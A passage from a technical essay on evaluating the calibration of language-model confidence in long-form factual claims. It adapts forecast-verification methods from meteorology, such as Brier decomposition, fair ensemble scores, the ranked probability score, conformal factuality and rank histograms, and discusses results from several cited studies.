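| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at 0.40 merges with the 0 at 0.45 to give 0.5, which is still higher than the 0 at 0.55, so all three merge to 0.33. The three claims from 0.60 to 0.75 merge in the same way. Plotting the fitted values against the stated ones gives a reliability diagram. Its flat stretches are the bins, and the merging sets their number and edges, so nobody has to choose them.

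The fitted values also give a version of Murphy's decomposition that is exact for any set of confidence values, whereas binning leaves a remainder when values in the same bin differ. The Brier score is 0.180 for the ten stated values, 0.133 for the fitted values, and 0.240 for the base rate of 0.6. Miscalibration is the stated values' score minus the fitted values' score, or 0.047. Discrimination, the counterpart of resolution, is the base rate's score minus the fitted values' score, or 0.107. As before, 0.047 − 0.107 + 0.240 = 0.180, the score of the stated values.

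For the forecasts at Niamey, where the uncertainty was 0.244, Dimitriadis and colleagues obtained these results.

| Forecast | Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble of 52 model runs | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Past rainfall records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model based only on data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

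The ensemble distinguished wet days from dry ones better than the rainfall records did, but its probabilities were so far off that it scored worse than the base rate. Agreement between sampled responses had the same problem with science and geography claims. Decomposing the Brier score shows that both methods contain information that recalibration might recover, which the overall score alone would not show.

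How much it would recover is less certain. Subtracting the ensemble's miscalibration would give a score of 0.200, but that uses a correction fitted to the same 86 days. The corrected ensemble in the third row only reached 0.232. Fitted values follow chance patterns in a small sample, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually show some miscalibration. To allow for this, Dimitriadis and colleagues repeatedly simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities and draw a band around the diagonal showing how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. The band assumes that cases are independent, but claims from one response may not be.

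The assumption that accuracy rises with confidence can also fail. In the study by Ghinassi and colleagues, Gemini's accuracy on questions about audio was slightly lower when its six answers agreed more. If accuracy falls steadily as confidence rises, isotonic regression fits a flat line, as it would if the confidence values contained no information. An AUROC below 0.5 would distinguish falling accuracy from uninformative confidence.

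### Easy topics and hard topics

The joint distribution leaves out which response each claim came from, and that can make confidence look more useful than it is. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of claims about famous and obscure people. It gives a confidence of 0.95 to every claim about a famous person, and 95 percent of those are true. It gives 0.5 to every claim about an obscure person, and half of those are true.

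Within any one biography, all the claims have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence values can't be used to find errors. When the claims from all the biographies are pooled, about 66 percent of the true ones concern famous people, and 91 percent of the false ones concern obscure people. In 60 percent of the pairs of one true and one false claim, the true claim is about someone famous and the false one is about someone obscure, so the true claim has the higher confidence. In another 37 percent, the two confidences tie. The pooled AUROC is 0.60 + 0.37/2 = 0.78, the ECE is 0, and the Brier skill is 25 percent.

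Meteorologists have long known about this problem. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes an imaginary planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather. The best anyone can do is draw forecasts at random from each island's own past temperatures. If one island is warmer than the other, the usual scores still show skill, because they compare every forecast with the average of the two climates. Suppose the temperature is above zero on 84 percent of days on one island and 16 percent on the other. Forecasts that state the right percentage for each island then have a Brier score of 0.13, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent, which gives an apparent skill of nearly one half.

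Hamill and Juras also found the effect in real forecasts. They graded 25 winters of United States forecasts of at least 5 mm of rain using the equitable threat score, which measures correct yes-or-no forecasts after allowing for lucky hits. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they split locations into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores.

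There is good evidence of the same effect in language models, though so far only for whole answers and not for single claims. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, had five open models answer mathematics and science questions many times each, and scored every answer by how probable its chosen tokens were relative to the alternatives. Most of the pooled AUROC came from telling easy questions from hard ones. A measure based on the gap between the most probable token and the twentieth had a pooled AUROC of 0.80, which fell to 0.58 when only right and wrong answers to the same question were compared. For a simpler measure, the average log probability of the most likely token, the figures were 0.70 and 0.51.

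Pooling can change which method looks best. Ghinassi and colleagues compared two measures, one of how widely a model's answers differ and one of how closely its reasoning matches the images and sounds in the question. The first had a higher AUROC when four sets of questions were pooled (0.64 against 0.61), but a slightly lower one when AUROC was averaged over the four sets (0.60 against 0.61).

The skill that pooling adds can be useful. Knowing that biographies of obscure people contain more errors would help an editor who has 100 biographies and time to check 20, but it wouldn't help someone with one biography decide which sentence to check. A study should therefore report skill both with and without pooling. Bouchard and colleagues give one AUROC for each model and dataset, so their results could partly reflect differences between easy and hard subjects. Amit and colleagues separated the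 two kinds of comparison for SALT, where the units were numbers and letters rather than factual claims.

### Scoring within groups

For AUROC, the remedy is to compare true and false claims only within the same response and then average. A response without both true and false claims has no pairs to compare and drops out, so a study should report how many responses dropped out and how it averaged the rest. A response with 13 true and 12 false claims has 156 pairs, but one with 24 true claims and one false claim has only 24. Weighting every pair equally therefore gives more weight to responses with many errors. Zhou and colleagues' 0.58 came from weighting pairs equally, whereas weighting questions equally gave 0.62.

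Hamill and Juras offer two ways to calculate skill from the Brier score. The first replaces the overall base rate with each group's own, so the reference score is the average of bₖ(1 − bₖ) over the groups. For the famous and obscure people, this is (0.0475 + 0.25)/2 = 0.149. The model's Brier score is also 0.149, so its skill is 0, as it should be. The second computes a skill score for each group and averages those scores.

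The two calculations can give different results. Suppose the model gets better at separating true from false claims about obscure people, which lowers its Brier score there from 0.25 to 0.15, but does not improve on famous people. Its skill is 34 percent by the first calculation and 20 percent by the second. The first gives more weight to hard topics because they contain more uncertainty. The second weights both topics equally, but it can be very unstable on easy topics, where the reference score is close to 0. The first seems the safer default for claims, as long as the results for each topic are reported beside it.

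Single responses usually contain too few claims to serve as groups for computing base rates. A base rate computed from the same few claims it is scored on fits them too closely, so the reference forecast scores better than it should. If every claim has a 0.72 chance of being true and the model assigns each a probability of 0.72, its skill should be 0. Measured skill is instead about −4 percent when base rates come from responses of 25 claims, and −25 percent when they come from responses of five. It is better to group many similar prompts, for example by how well known their subjects are, and to estimate the base rates from separate data.

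Hamill and Juras also advise scoring a forecaster who states only each group's base rate, to confirm that the method gives that forecaster no skill. This takes little effort once the labels exist. Another suggestion is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as "warmer than the local median" in weather forecasting. This is harder to apply to factual claims, because a fact-checker can't look up whether a claim is "truer than usual for this topic".

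Pooling can hide poor calibration too. If the model gave a confidence of 0.725 to every claim about famous and obscure people, the pooled ECE would be 0, but its confidence would be 22.5 points too low for famous people and 22.5 points too high for obscure ones. A reliability diagram for each group would show both errors.

### When confidence is a share of ten samples

Agreement methods count how many sampled responses support a claim. That count varies by chance, and the ordinary Brier score penalizes the variation. If the model supports a claim in a proportion r of all the responses it might write, and i of m sampled responses support it, the expected score is

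E[(i/m − y)²] = (r − y)² + r(1 − r)/m.

The first term is the score the model would get with unlimited samples, and the second is a penalty for having only m samples. When r is 0.72, the penalty is 0.020 with ten samples and 0.040 with five, the number Fan and colleagues used. If 72 percent of such claims are true, the model is perfectly calibrated and its skill should be 0, but its measured skill would be −10 percent with ten samples and −20 percent with five. Comparing a method that uses five samples with one that uses ten is therefore unfair to the first.

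The penalty also favours overconfidence. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives the example of an event with a probability of 1/4 and an ensemble with one member. If the member is a random draw that predicts the event a quarter of the time, the expected Brier score is 3/8. If it never predicts the event, it gets a better expected score of 1/4. The effect shrinks as the ensemble grows. An ensemble of four scores best when each member predicts the event 17 percent of the time, and an ensemble of eight when each predicts it 21 percent of the time. For claims that are true 72 percent of the time, the best rate of support would be about 78 percent with five samples and 74 percent with ten.

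Ferro calls a score fair if an ensemble does best when its members have the same distribution as the outcome. The fair version of the Brier score subtracts an estimate of the penalty:

fair Brier = (i/m − y)² − i(m − i) / [m²(m − 1)].

On average, i(m − i) equals m(m − 1)r(1 − r), so the subtracted term averages r(1 − r)/m, which is the penalty above. With ten samples, the subtracted term's denominator is 900.

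| Samples that support the claim | Subtracted | Ordinary score if true | Fair score if true | Ordinary score if false | Fair score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.360 | 0.333 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.028 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.222 |

A true claim supported by nine of its ten samples gets the same fair score as one supported by all ten. Ferro shows that every fair score in the class he studied has this property. Without it, a model could improve its score by never producing a dissenting sample, even where a little doubt was justified.

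For methods that measure support on a scale from 0 to 1, we subtract the sample variance of the m values divided by m, by the same reasoning. For the earlier claim that Lindqvist finished her doctorate in 1938, the correction is 0.023, close to the 0.027 for six votes out of ten. These corrections are as large as some differences between published methods.

The formula requires independent samples. Responses drawn separately from the same prompt are independent, even if they all repeat the same mistake. In that case r is high for a false claim, and the fair score rightly penalizes it. The response that the claim came from should not be among the ten, since it supports the claim by construction. Ten answers that a model writes in a single response are not independent, because each can depend on the ones before it.

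Ferro also derives a correction for samples that all have the same correlation c with one another. It multiplies the subtracted term by 1 + cm/(1 − c), where m is the number of samples. With ten samples and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.5, so even a modest correlation greatly increases the subtracted term. c must come from a source other than the samples being scored, because estimating it from them makes the score no longer fair.

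The fair score grades the rate at which the model would support a claim over unlimited samples, so it suits comparisons between models or between methods with different numbers of samples. If an application draws ten samples and shows the reader "60 percent", the ordinary Brier score is the right one to use, because the figure the reader sees includes sampling noise.

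## How can confidence in a whole response be graded?

A response-level confidence may be the probability that a text contains no false claim. The outcome is then yes or no, and the Brier score and its decomposition work as they do for single claims. But there are far fewer cases, since a thousand claims may come from only 40 responses. With 40 responses spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.16 by chance. Many response-level methods forecast other kinds of outcomes, such as wording or a grade, and these need other scores.

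### Sequence probability and semantic entropy

Because a text's probability falls with every added token, ranking responses by it can put a short false text above a long true one.

Semantic entropy uses several sampled answers instead of one. In its simplest form, a program groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If group c holds a share P(c) of the answers, the entropy is

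H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Suppose we ask a model ten times when Marta Lindqvist finished her doctorate, and it answers 1938 six times, 1939 twice, and 1937 and 1940 once each. The entropy of these answers is 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. Entropy is not a probability, so we must convert it into one before we can check its calibration, for example by using labelled answers. It also describes the question rather than any one answer, so it is 1.09 whether the user received 1938 or 1940.

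The method works less well on long texts because two biographies count as having the same meaning only if each implies the other, and one extra detail is enough to separate them. Ten biographies that contain no errors may therefore form ten groups and get the maximum entropy, just as ten false ones would. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGSC* that responses may also differ in topic. A model asked to "Tell me about Einstein" may write about his academic work in one response and his personal life in the next. They measured how uncertainty correlated with factuality in Llama 3 70B's responses to LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 topics. A good uncertainty measure would have a strongly negative correlation, but semantic entropy's was only −0.07.

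Their own method checks how well the other responses support each sentence. It splits some unclear sentences into separate facts, leaves out sentences that look irrelevant, and weights the rest by topic. In the same setting it reached a rank correlation of −0.23, which is still weak. The topic weights cannot have contributed, because the published formula simplifies to a plain average when each sentence's weights over the topics add up to 1 and each topic counts in proportion to the total weight of its sentences, as they do here. Any gain over a plain average has to come from the splitting and the omissions.

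### Grading likeness to human text

One can also treat a model's whole distribution over texts as the forecast and a text that someone actually wrote as the outcome. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed a score of this kind because their model produces several tokens in one step. It can draw samples but cannot compute their probabilities. They used the Brier score in a form where higher is better:

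2P(y) − Σ P(x)²,

where y is the actual text and the sum runs over every possible text x. This is 1 minus Brier's original score.

Two samples, x₁ and x₂, are enough to estimate the score 2P(y) − Σ P(x)². P(y) is the chance that a sample matches the actual text, y, and Σ P(x)² is the chance that two samples match each other. The estimate adds 1 for each sample that matches y and subtracts 1 if the samples match each other.

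| The two samples | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Both match the actual text | 1 |
| One matches | 1 |
| Neither matches, and they differ | 0 |
| Neither matches, and they are identical | −1 |

The last row penalizes confident errors. When only two outcomes are possible, the estimate equals 1 minus twice Ferro's fair Brier score for a two-member ensemble.

Two independently written paragraphs almost never match word for word, so the estimate for whole paragraphs would nearly always be 0. Shao and colleagues instead score stretches of one, two, three and four tokens, each predicted from the human text before it. They take the geometric mean of the four scores, multiply it by 100 and call the result BrierLM. Across conventional models at different stages of training, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.97 with cross-entropy, the logarithmic score that developers normally use. The correlation is negative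 because lower cross-entropy is better.

A model gets the best expected BrierLM when its distribution matches that of the texts, whether or not the texts are true. For example, suppose that 70 percent of texts about Lindqvist give the wrong name for her prize and the rest give the right one, and treat each name as one token. A model that reproduces both names in these proportions has an expected score of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 before scaling. A model that always gives the right name has an expected score of 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.40. BrierLM is therefore a sound measure of how well a model predicts text, but not of whether the model's confidence in facts is justified.

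### Forecasting a grade

Huang and colleagues had models forecast the grade their answers would receive, on a scale such as 0 to 5. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the five models tested were older ones, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. However, their two methods for obtaining a distribution over grades do not depend on those models.

In the first method, self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer ten times, with instructions like the judge's but without the reference answer. If it gives a 4 six times, the forecast probability of a 4 is 0.6. In the second, sampling agreement, the model answers the question nine more times, and the similarity between its first answer and each of the others counts as a grade. For one set of factual questions, similarity was the share of the first answer's claims that also appeared in the other answer. This assumes that an answer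 sharing 80 percent of its claims with another should get about 80 percent of the marks.

To compare these forecasts with the actual grades, Huang and colleagues defined ECE-M. For each grade s, they compute the ECE of the probability given to that grade. They then weight the results by fₛ, the share of answers that received it:

ECE-M = Σ fₛ × ECE(s).

They also calculated the correlation between the expected and actual grades. GPT-4 graded the answers for three of the four tasks below, and for the other, a program compared the model's list with the correct one. The figures are averages over the five models, with sequence likelihood as a baseline.

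| Task | ECE-M: sequence likelihood | ECE-M: self-evaluation | ECE-M: agreement | Correlation: sequence likelihood | Correlation: self-evaluation | Correlation: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (ASQA) | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.183 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.468 |
| Questions answered by a list (QAMPARI) | 0.274 | 0.428 | 0.262 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.391 |
| Simple explanations (ELI5) | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.249 | −0.119 | 0.269 | 0.249 |
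| News summaries (CNNDM) | 0.772 | 0.152 | 0.645 | −0.075 | 0.192 | 0.155 |

Agreement worked best on the two factual tasks, and self-evaluation worked best on the summaries. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier to measure when answers consist of facts. Also, two good summaries of the same article may select different points.

Keeping the whole distribution of similarities improved calibration. In a simpler version of agreement based on shared words, replacing the nine similarities with their average raised ECE-M on ASQA from 0.288 to 0.359. The correlation did not change because it depends only on the average. Better answers did not bring better calibration. GPT-3.5 had the highest grades on ASQA but the worst ECE-M of the five models (0.267), while Llama 3 8B had the best (0.143).

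A third measure, selective F1, scores how well a model picks out its own good answers by combining the share of selected answers that are good with the share of good answers selected. It can reward overconfidence. If 83 percent of summaries are good, a model that selects every summary scores 0.91. One baseline, in which the model was only prompted to judge whether its answer was true, reached 0.906 on summaries despite an ECE-M of 0.785.

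### Why the order of the grades matters

Sequence likelihood put nearly all its probability on a grade of 0, because the probability of a long text is close to zero. Even so, its ECE-M on ASQA was slightly better than that of self-evaluation. The formula explains how this can happen. For a forecast that is always certain of 0, the ECE is 1 − f₀ at grade 0 and fₛ at every other grade, so

ECE-M = f₀(1 − f₀) + f₁² + f₂² + f₃² + f₄² + f₅².

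If the grades from 1 to 5 are equally common and nobody gets a 0, this forecast is wrong every time but has an ECE-M of only 0.20. If 87 percent of answers get a 4 and the rest get a 3, the same forecast has an ECE-M of 0.77, about the same as sequence likelihood had on the summaries. ECE-M depends heavily on how widely the grades are spread, so comparing it across tasks can mislead.

ECE-M also ignores the distance between grades. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 4, and one model was certain of a 3 while another was certain of a 0. A Brier score summed over the six grades is 2 for both models. The ranked probability score (RPS) compares cumulative probabilities instead.

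| Probability of this grade or lower | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast of 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual grade of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forecast of 3 differs from the outcome in one column and the forecast of 0 differs in four, so their scores are 1 and 4 (or 0.2 and 0.8 after division by the number of columns).

The RPS also distinguishes between less certain forecasts. If the outcome is a 4, a model that gives 10 percent to a 3, 60 percent to a 4 and 30 percent to a 5 has an undivided RPS of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If it moves the 10 percent from a 3 to a 0, the RPS rises to 0.13, but the Brier score stays at 0.26.

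Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ECE-M ignores distance, so they report the correlation. But correlation misses a constant error. If a model's expected grade is always two points too high, the correlation is 1, while the RPS would penalize every answer. They did not use the RPS, so applying it to graded answers is an inference from its use in weather forecasting.

When judges disagree, the RPS can be averaged over their grades, and the score remains proper. If three judges grade an answer 4, 4 and 3, the best forecast gives a probability of two thirds to a 4 and one third to a 3. Its average RPS is still 0.22 because the judges disagree.

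Repeated self-grading adds sampling noise, as it did for claims. The RPS is a sum of Brier scores, one for each column above, so the fair correction applies to each column. If the forecast with an RPS of 0.10 came from ten self-gradings, the corrections are 0.010 and 0.023, and subtracting them gives a fair score of 0.067.

The RPS combines calibration and resolution in one number. To check calibration alone, one could borrow the expected thresholded calibration error (ETCE), which Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025) devised in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* for forecasts of rainfall over the next few hours. Their forecasting model assigns a probability to each of 12 ranges of rainfall. The usual ECE checks only the most probable range, but a road maintenance crew may need the chances of exceeding both 1 mm and 10 mm of snow. The ETCE therefore computes a calibration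 error for the probability of exceeding each threshold, then averages the errors.

For grades, the thresholds would run from "at least 1" to "at least 5". In the earlier example, the forecast is always certain of 0, while grades 1 to 5 are equally common. It gives every threshold a probability of 0, but the answers reach the thresholds 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time. If bins are weighted by their number of cases, the ETCE is 0.60, compared with an ECE-M of 0.20.

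Kurki and colleagues weighted all bins equally, because rain is rare and dry cases would otherwise dominate. With a few hundred graded answers, equal weights would let a bin with two answers count as much as one with 200. Like ECE, the ETCE is 0 for a forecaster who always states the base rates, so it cannot replace the RPS.

In their tests, the best correction lowered the ETCE from 0.079 to 0.060. It used a second model to flag forecasts that were probably wrong and reduced the confidence of only those. Adjusting every forecast by the same factor did not help (0.080).

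### What averaging over claims hides

When the target is the share of true claims, the average of the claim confidences is a natural forecast, as in Bouchard and colleagues' experiments. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares the calibration of such averages with that of the individual claim confidences for seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. Some of its results for biographies are below. "Agreement" is the share of 20 sampled responses that support a claim.

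| Model and estimate | ECE: claims | ECE: responses | Brier: claims | Brier: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, agreement | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3 8B, stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.290 | 0.117 |
| Mistral 7B, agreement | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.190 | 0.038 |
| Mistral 7B, P(True) with the topic given | 0.248 | 0.083 | 0.260 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2 7B, agreement | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.167 | 0.032 |

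The contrast between responses and single claims is largest for P(True) with Mistral. Its ECE for responses was 0.083, which looks tolerable, but its confidence in single claims was off by 0.248 on average.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a response. Suppose every response has 20 claims. The model gives ten of them a confidence of 0.9, but only six are true. It gives the other ten a confidence of 0.5, but eight are true. Average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.7, so the response-level ECE is 0. The claim-level ECE is 0.3, and anyone who looked for errors by checking the ten low-confidence claims would find two and miss the four among the high-confidence claims.

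The Brier scores in the table are weak evidence that averaging hides errors, because the response-level score will be lower for any model and any estimate, apart from small effects of how many claims each response has. The study scores each response by the squared difference between its average confidence and its share of true claims, and the square of an average error can never exceed the average of the squared errors. Suppose each response has 25 independent claims, each with a 0.72 chance of being true, and the model always states 0.72. The Brier score is 0.202 for claims and 0.008 for responses, although both are calculated from the same claims and confidences. ECE can be higher for responses than for claims, so the ECE columns are better evidence that averaging hides errors.

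Averages also hide how confidence changes within a response. In the study, P(True) and stated ratings fell as the text went on, while agreement was lowest in the middle. Agreement may be lower there because openings and conclusions contain general statements that many samples repeat, while the middle contains details that vary.

Even so, averaging claim scores forecast the share of true claims better than assessing the text as a unit. On Llama 3 8B's biographies, average agreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with that share, compared with 0.42 for semantic entropy and 0.30 for P(True) applied to the whole response. The study also had three models write each biography and kept the version with the highest confidence. The average share of true claims was 0.502 for the best single model, 0.556 when versions were chosen by a combination of claim-level estimates, and 0.484 when they were chosen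 by semantic entropy.

Claim-level calibration can itself be improved by combining agreement with stated ratings and weighting the two according to how much they differ. On biographies, this lowered Llama 3 8B's claim-level ECE from 0.100 to 0.041. Stated ratings were also better calibrated in the larger model, with an ECE of 0.106 for Llama 3 70B compared with 0.268 for the 8B version. The ECE of agreement was 0.100 for both.

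### Fixing the error rate in advance

Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality method deletes low-confidence claims so that a chosen share of responses, 1 − α, contain no false claim. Let V be the highest confidence of any false claim in a response. With N earlier labelled responses, the deletion threshold is the k-th lowest of their V values, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

For a new response from the same source, the chance of success is k/(N + 1), as in the earlier example with N = 99 and k = 90. This gives

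1 − α ≤ P(no false claim remains) < 1 − α + 1/(N + 1).

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) prove both limits in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, assuming that no two V values tie. The lower limit is the guarantee, and the upper limit shows that the method does not delete far more than necessary to meet it. The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. With 50 earlier responses, a 99 percent guarantee would need k = 51, but there are only 50 values to choose from, so the method has to delete every claim.

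A forecast of 90 percent for every response has no resolution, so a reader with ten shortened responses cannot tell which one is likely to contain an error.

The guarantee is also an average over possible collections of earlier responses. With a target of 90 percent, the success rate for a particular collection typically differs from the target by about 3 percentage points if it has 99 responses and about 1 point if it has 999. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) allows for this by aiming above the target, with a margin that shrinks as the data grow. However, its guarantee is that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer, and the others in the set may all be wrong.

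Success rates can differ between topics even when the overall rate is right. Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 long answers on each of eight topics, with a target success rate of 80 percent. They compared the standard method, which uses a single threshold for all topics, with an adaptive one. The adaptive method first learns from the wording of prompts how strict the threshold needs to be, then uses separate data to restore the overall guarantee. The table shows the percentage of shortened answers that contained no false claim.

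| Topic | Mistral 7B, standard | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, standard | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6 | 81.0 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| Movies | 83.6 | 79.1 | 87.7 | 80.0 |
| Landmarks | 73.3 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Artworks | 75.5 | 81.1 | 65.1 | 81.2 |
| Average distance from 80, all eight topics | 3.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

With the standard method, about 35 percent of Gemma's answers about artworks contained errors, instead of the intended 20 percent. The adaptive method removes most of this difference between topics, but its results varied more when the researchers split the data in other ways. It also cannot guarantee an 80 percent chance of an error-free answer for each prompt. Ye and colleagues note that an exact guarantee of this kind is impossible without further assumptions.

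Both methods delete most of the correct claims to reach their success rates. The standard method deleted 82 percent of Mistral's correct claims and 81 percent of Gemma's, leaving an average of 3.7 and 4.6 claims per answer, respectively. The figures for the adaptive method were nearly the same. The main obstacle is the confidence score, because if some false claims have high confidence, a threshold that removes them also removes most true claims.

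### Empty answers and changed conditions

Because an empty answer counts as a success, a method that deleted everything from 90 percent of responses and left errors in all the rest would meet a 90 percent target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore report the share of answers that still contain any claims, and the success rate among those answers alone. If the overall success rate is F and a share e of the answers is empty, the second figure is

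(F − e) / (1 − e).

With F = 0.9 and e = 0.6, only 75 percent of the answers that a user can read are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues also check whether the shortened answer contains enough correct information to answer the question, since a few true but marginal claims may not answer it.

Chen and colleagues tested biographies, mathematics problems and questions from search engines, and gave the models reference texts containing the necessary information. At high targets, every scoring method they compared on biographies kept only a limited share of the true claims. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring claims. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed much larger language models. Chen and colleagues report that it reduces computation more than a hundredfold, but their own estimates for this model and gpt-oss-20b differ by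 a factor of about 29.

The guarantee holds only if new responses resemble the earlier ones. Changing the wording of prompts, the model that writes the answers or the way a program splits answers into claims can break this condition. In one test, Chen and colleagues set the threshold on 50 labelled examples written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from the open model Qwen3-4B. The success rate could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was significant for mathematics. Some scoring methods stayed above the target but kept few true claims, and they behaved differently when another model wrote the answers.

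In another test, researchers replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in new biographies with plausible false ones. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of replacements grew. Planting enough false claims in the earlier responses as well brought the rate back to the target, but a user would have to know in advance how common such errors will be. It also left many more answers empty, because the scores could not separate the planted claims from true ones and the threshold had to rise until it removed both.

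## What changes when the claims in a response fail together?

Suppose two models each write ten claims about Marta Lindqvist and give every claim a confidence of 0.9. The first model's errors are independent. The second has a 10 percent chance of confusing her with another chemist, which makes all ten claims false, and otherwise makes no errors.

| | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
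| Share of claims that are true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average number of errors per response | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the number of errors | 0.9 | 9 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Chance that all ten claims are false | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

Over many responses, the two models have identical reliability diagrams and Brier scores for single claims. But a reader can use the second model's text unchecked far more often, and on the remaining occasions the whole text is worthless. For n claims that are each true with probability p, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ between any two claims, the variance of the number of errors is

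n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Here ρ is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the factor in brackets is 1 or 10.

Meteorologists also forecast linked quantities, such as the temperature at ten successive hours, and have developed tools for checking whether forecasts capture those links. No published study appears to have applied the histograms and scores described here to claims in long-form text, so the case for using them on language models still rests on an analogy with weather forecasting.

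### Checking the number of errors

The simplest check needs only a forecast of how many claims are false. The probability integral transform (PIT) shows where the actual number fell within that forecast. Let F(k) be the forecast probability of k errors or fewer, with F(−1) = 0. If a response has k errors, its PIT value is drawn uniformly at random between F(k − 1) and F(k). For independent errors, F(1) is 0.736 and F(2) is 0.930, so a response with two errors has a PIT value between them.

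If the forecasts are right, the PIT values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and their histogram is flat. A ∪-shape means very low and very high counts are more common than forecast, and a ∩-shape means they are rarer. A slope means the model makes more or fewer errors overall than forecast. Here is the result of forecasting independent errors for the second model, whose errors are linked.

| PIT value | Share if the forecast were right | Actual share |
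|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.35 to 0.95 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.95 to 1 | 5% | 10% |

The histogram is ∪-shaped, with an empty middle and too many responses at both ends. Poor confidence values can also produce this shape, for example if they are too high for some responses and too low for others. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore suggest checking the calibration of the individual quantities first.

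A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) points out that the histogram should also be flat within different kinds of cases. For biographies, that would mean plotting separate histograms for famous and obscure people, since pooling them can hide errors, as it can in a reliability diagram.

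### Checking which claims fail

Multivariate rank histograms take into account which claims are false, while error counts record only how many are. The forecast is an ensemble of possible outcomes, each written as a row that marks every claim true or false. In the method described by Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013) in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, a formula called a pre-rank function first reduces every row, including the actual outcome, to one number. The method then sorts the rows by that number, breaking ties at random, and the histogram shows how often the actual outcome took each position. If the forecast is calibrated, all positions are equally common.

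Average ranking ranks each entry within its column, then averages the ranks along each row. With no coded as 0 and yes as 1, each false claim lowers the row's average in proportion to the number of rows with a yes in that column. The ranking therefore counts errors, giving more weight to those in claims that have a yes in most rows.

Suppose 19 members have independent errors but the actual outcomes are linked. The outcome takes the lowest of the 20 positions when all ten claims are false, which happens 10 percent of the time instead of 5. When all ten are true, the outcome ties with about seven members at the top, so it lands somewhere among the highest positions. The result is again a ∪-shape. The formulas of Thorarinsdottir and colleagues imply that, with a large ensemble and ten fully linked quantities, the actual outcome's number varies ten times as much as a member's, the same factor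 as in the opening example.

Forecasts with links that are too strong give a ∩-shape. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) interprets the two shapes the same way. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen swap the labels in their text, but their simulation settings agree with this interpretation.

The pre-rank function determines what the histogram can detect. Band depth ranking measures how central a row is. For yes-or-no claims, its formula reduces to the average number of rows that give the same answer. An older method counts the rows that are no higher than the ranked row in any column, and it works poorly when there are many quantities. In a simulation with 15 quantities and 19 members, its histogram looked almost flat even though the ensemble had only half the correct spread.

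*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) advises forecasters to choose the function based on what they want to learn. For biographies, the function could count false dates or indicate whether every claim about education is true.

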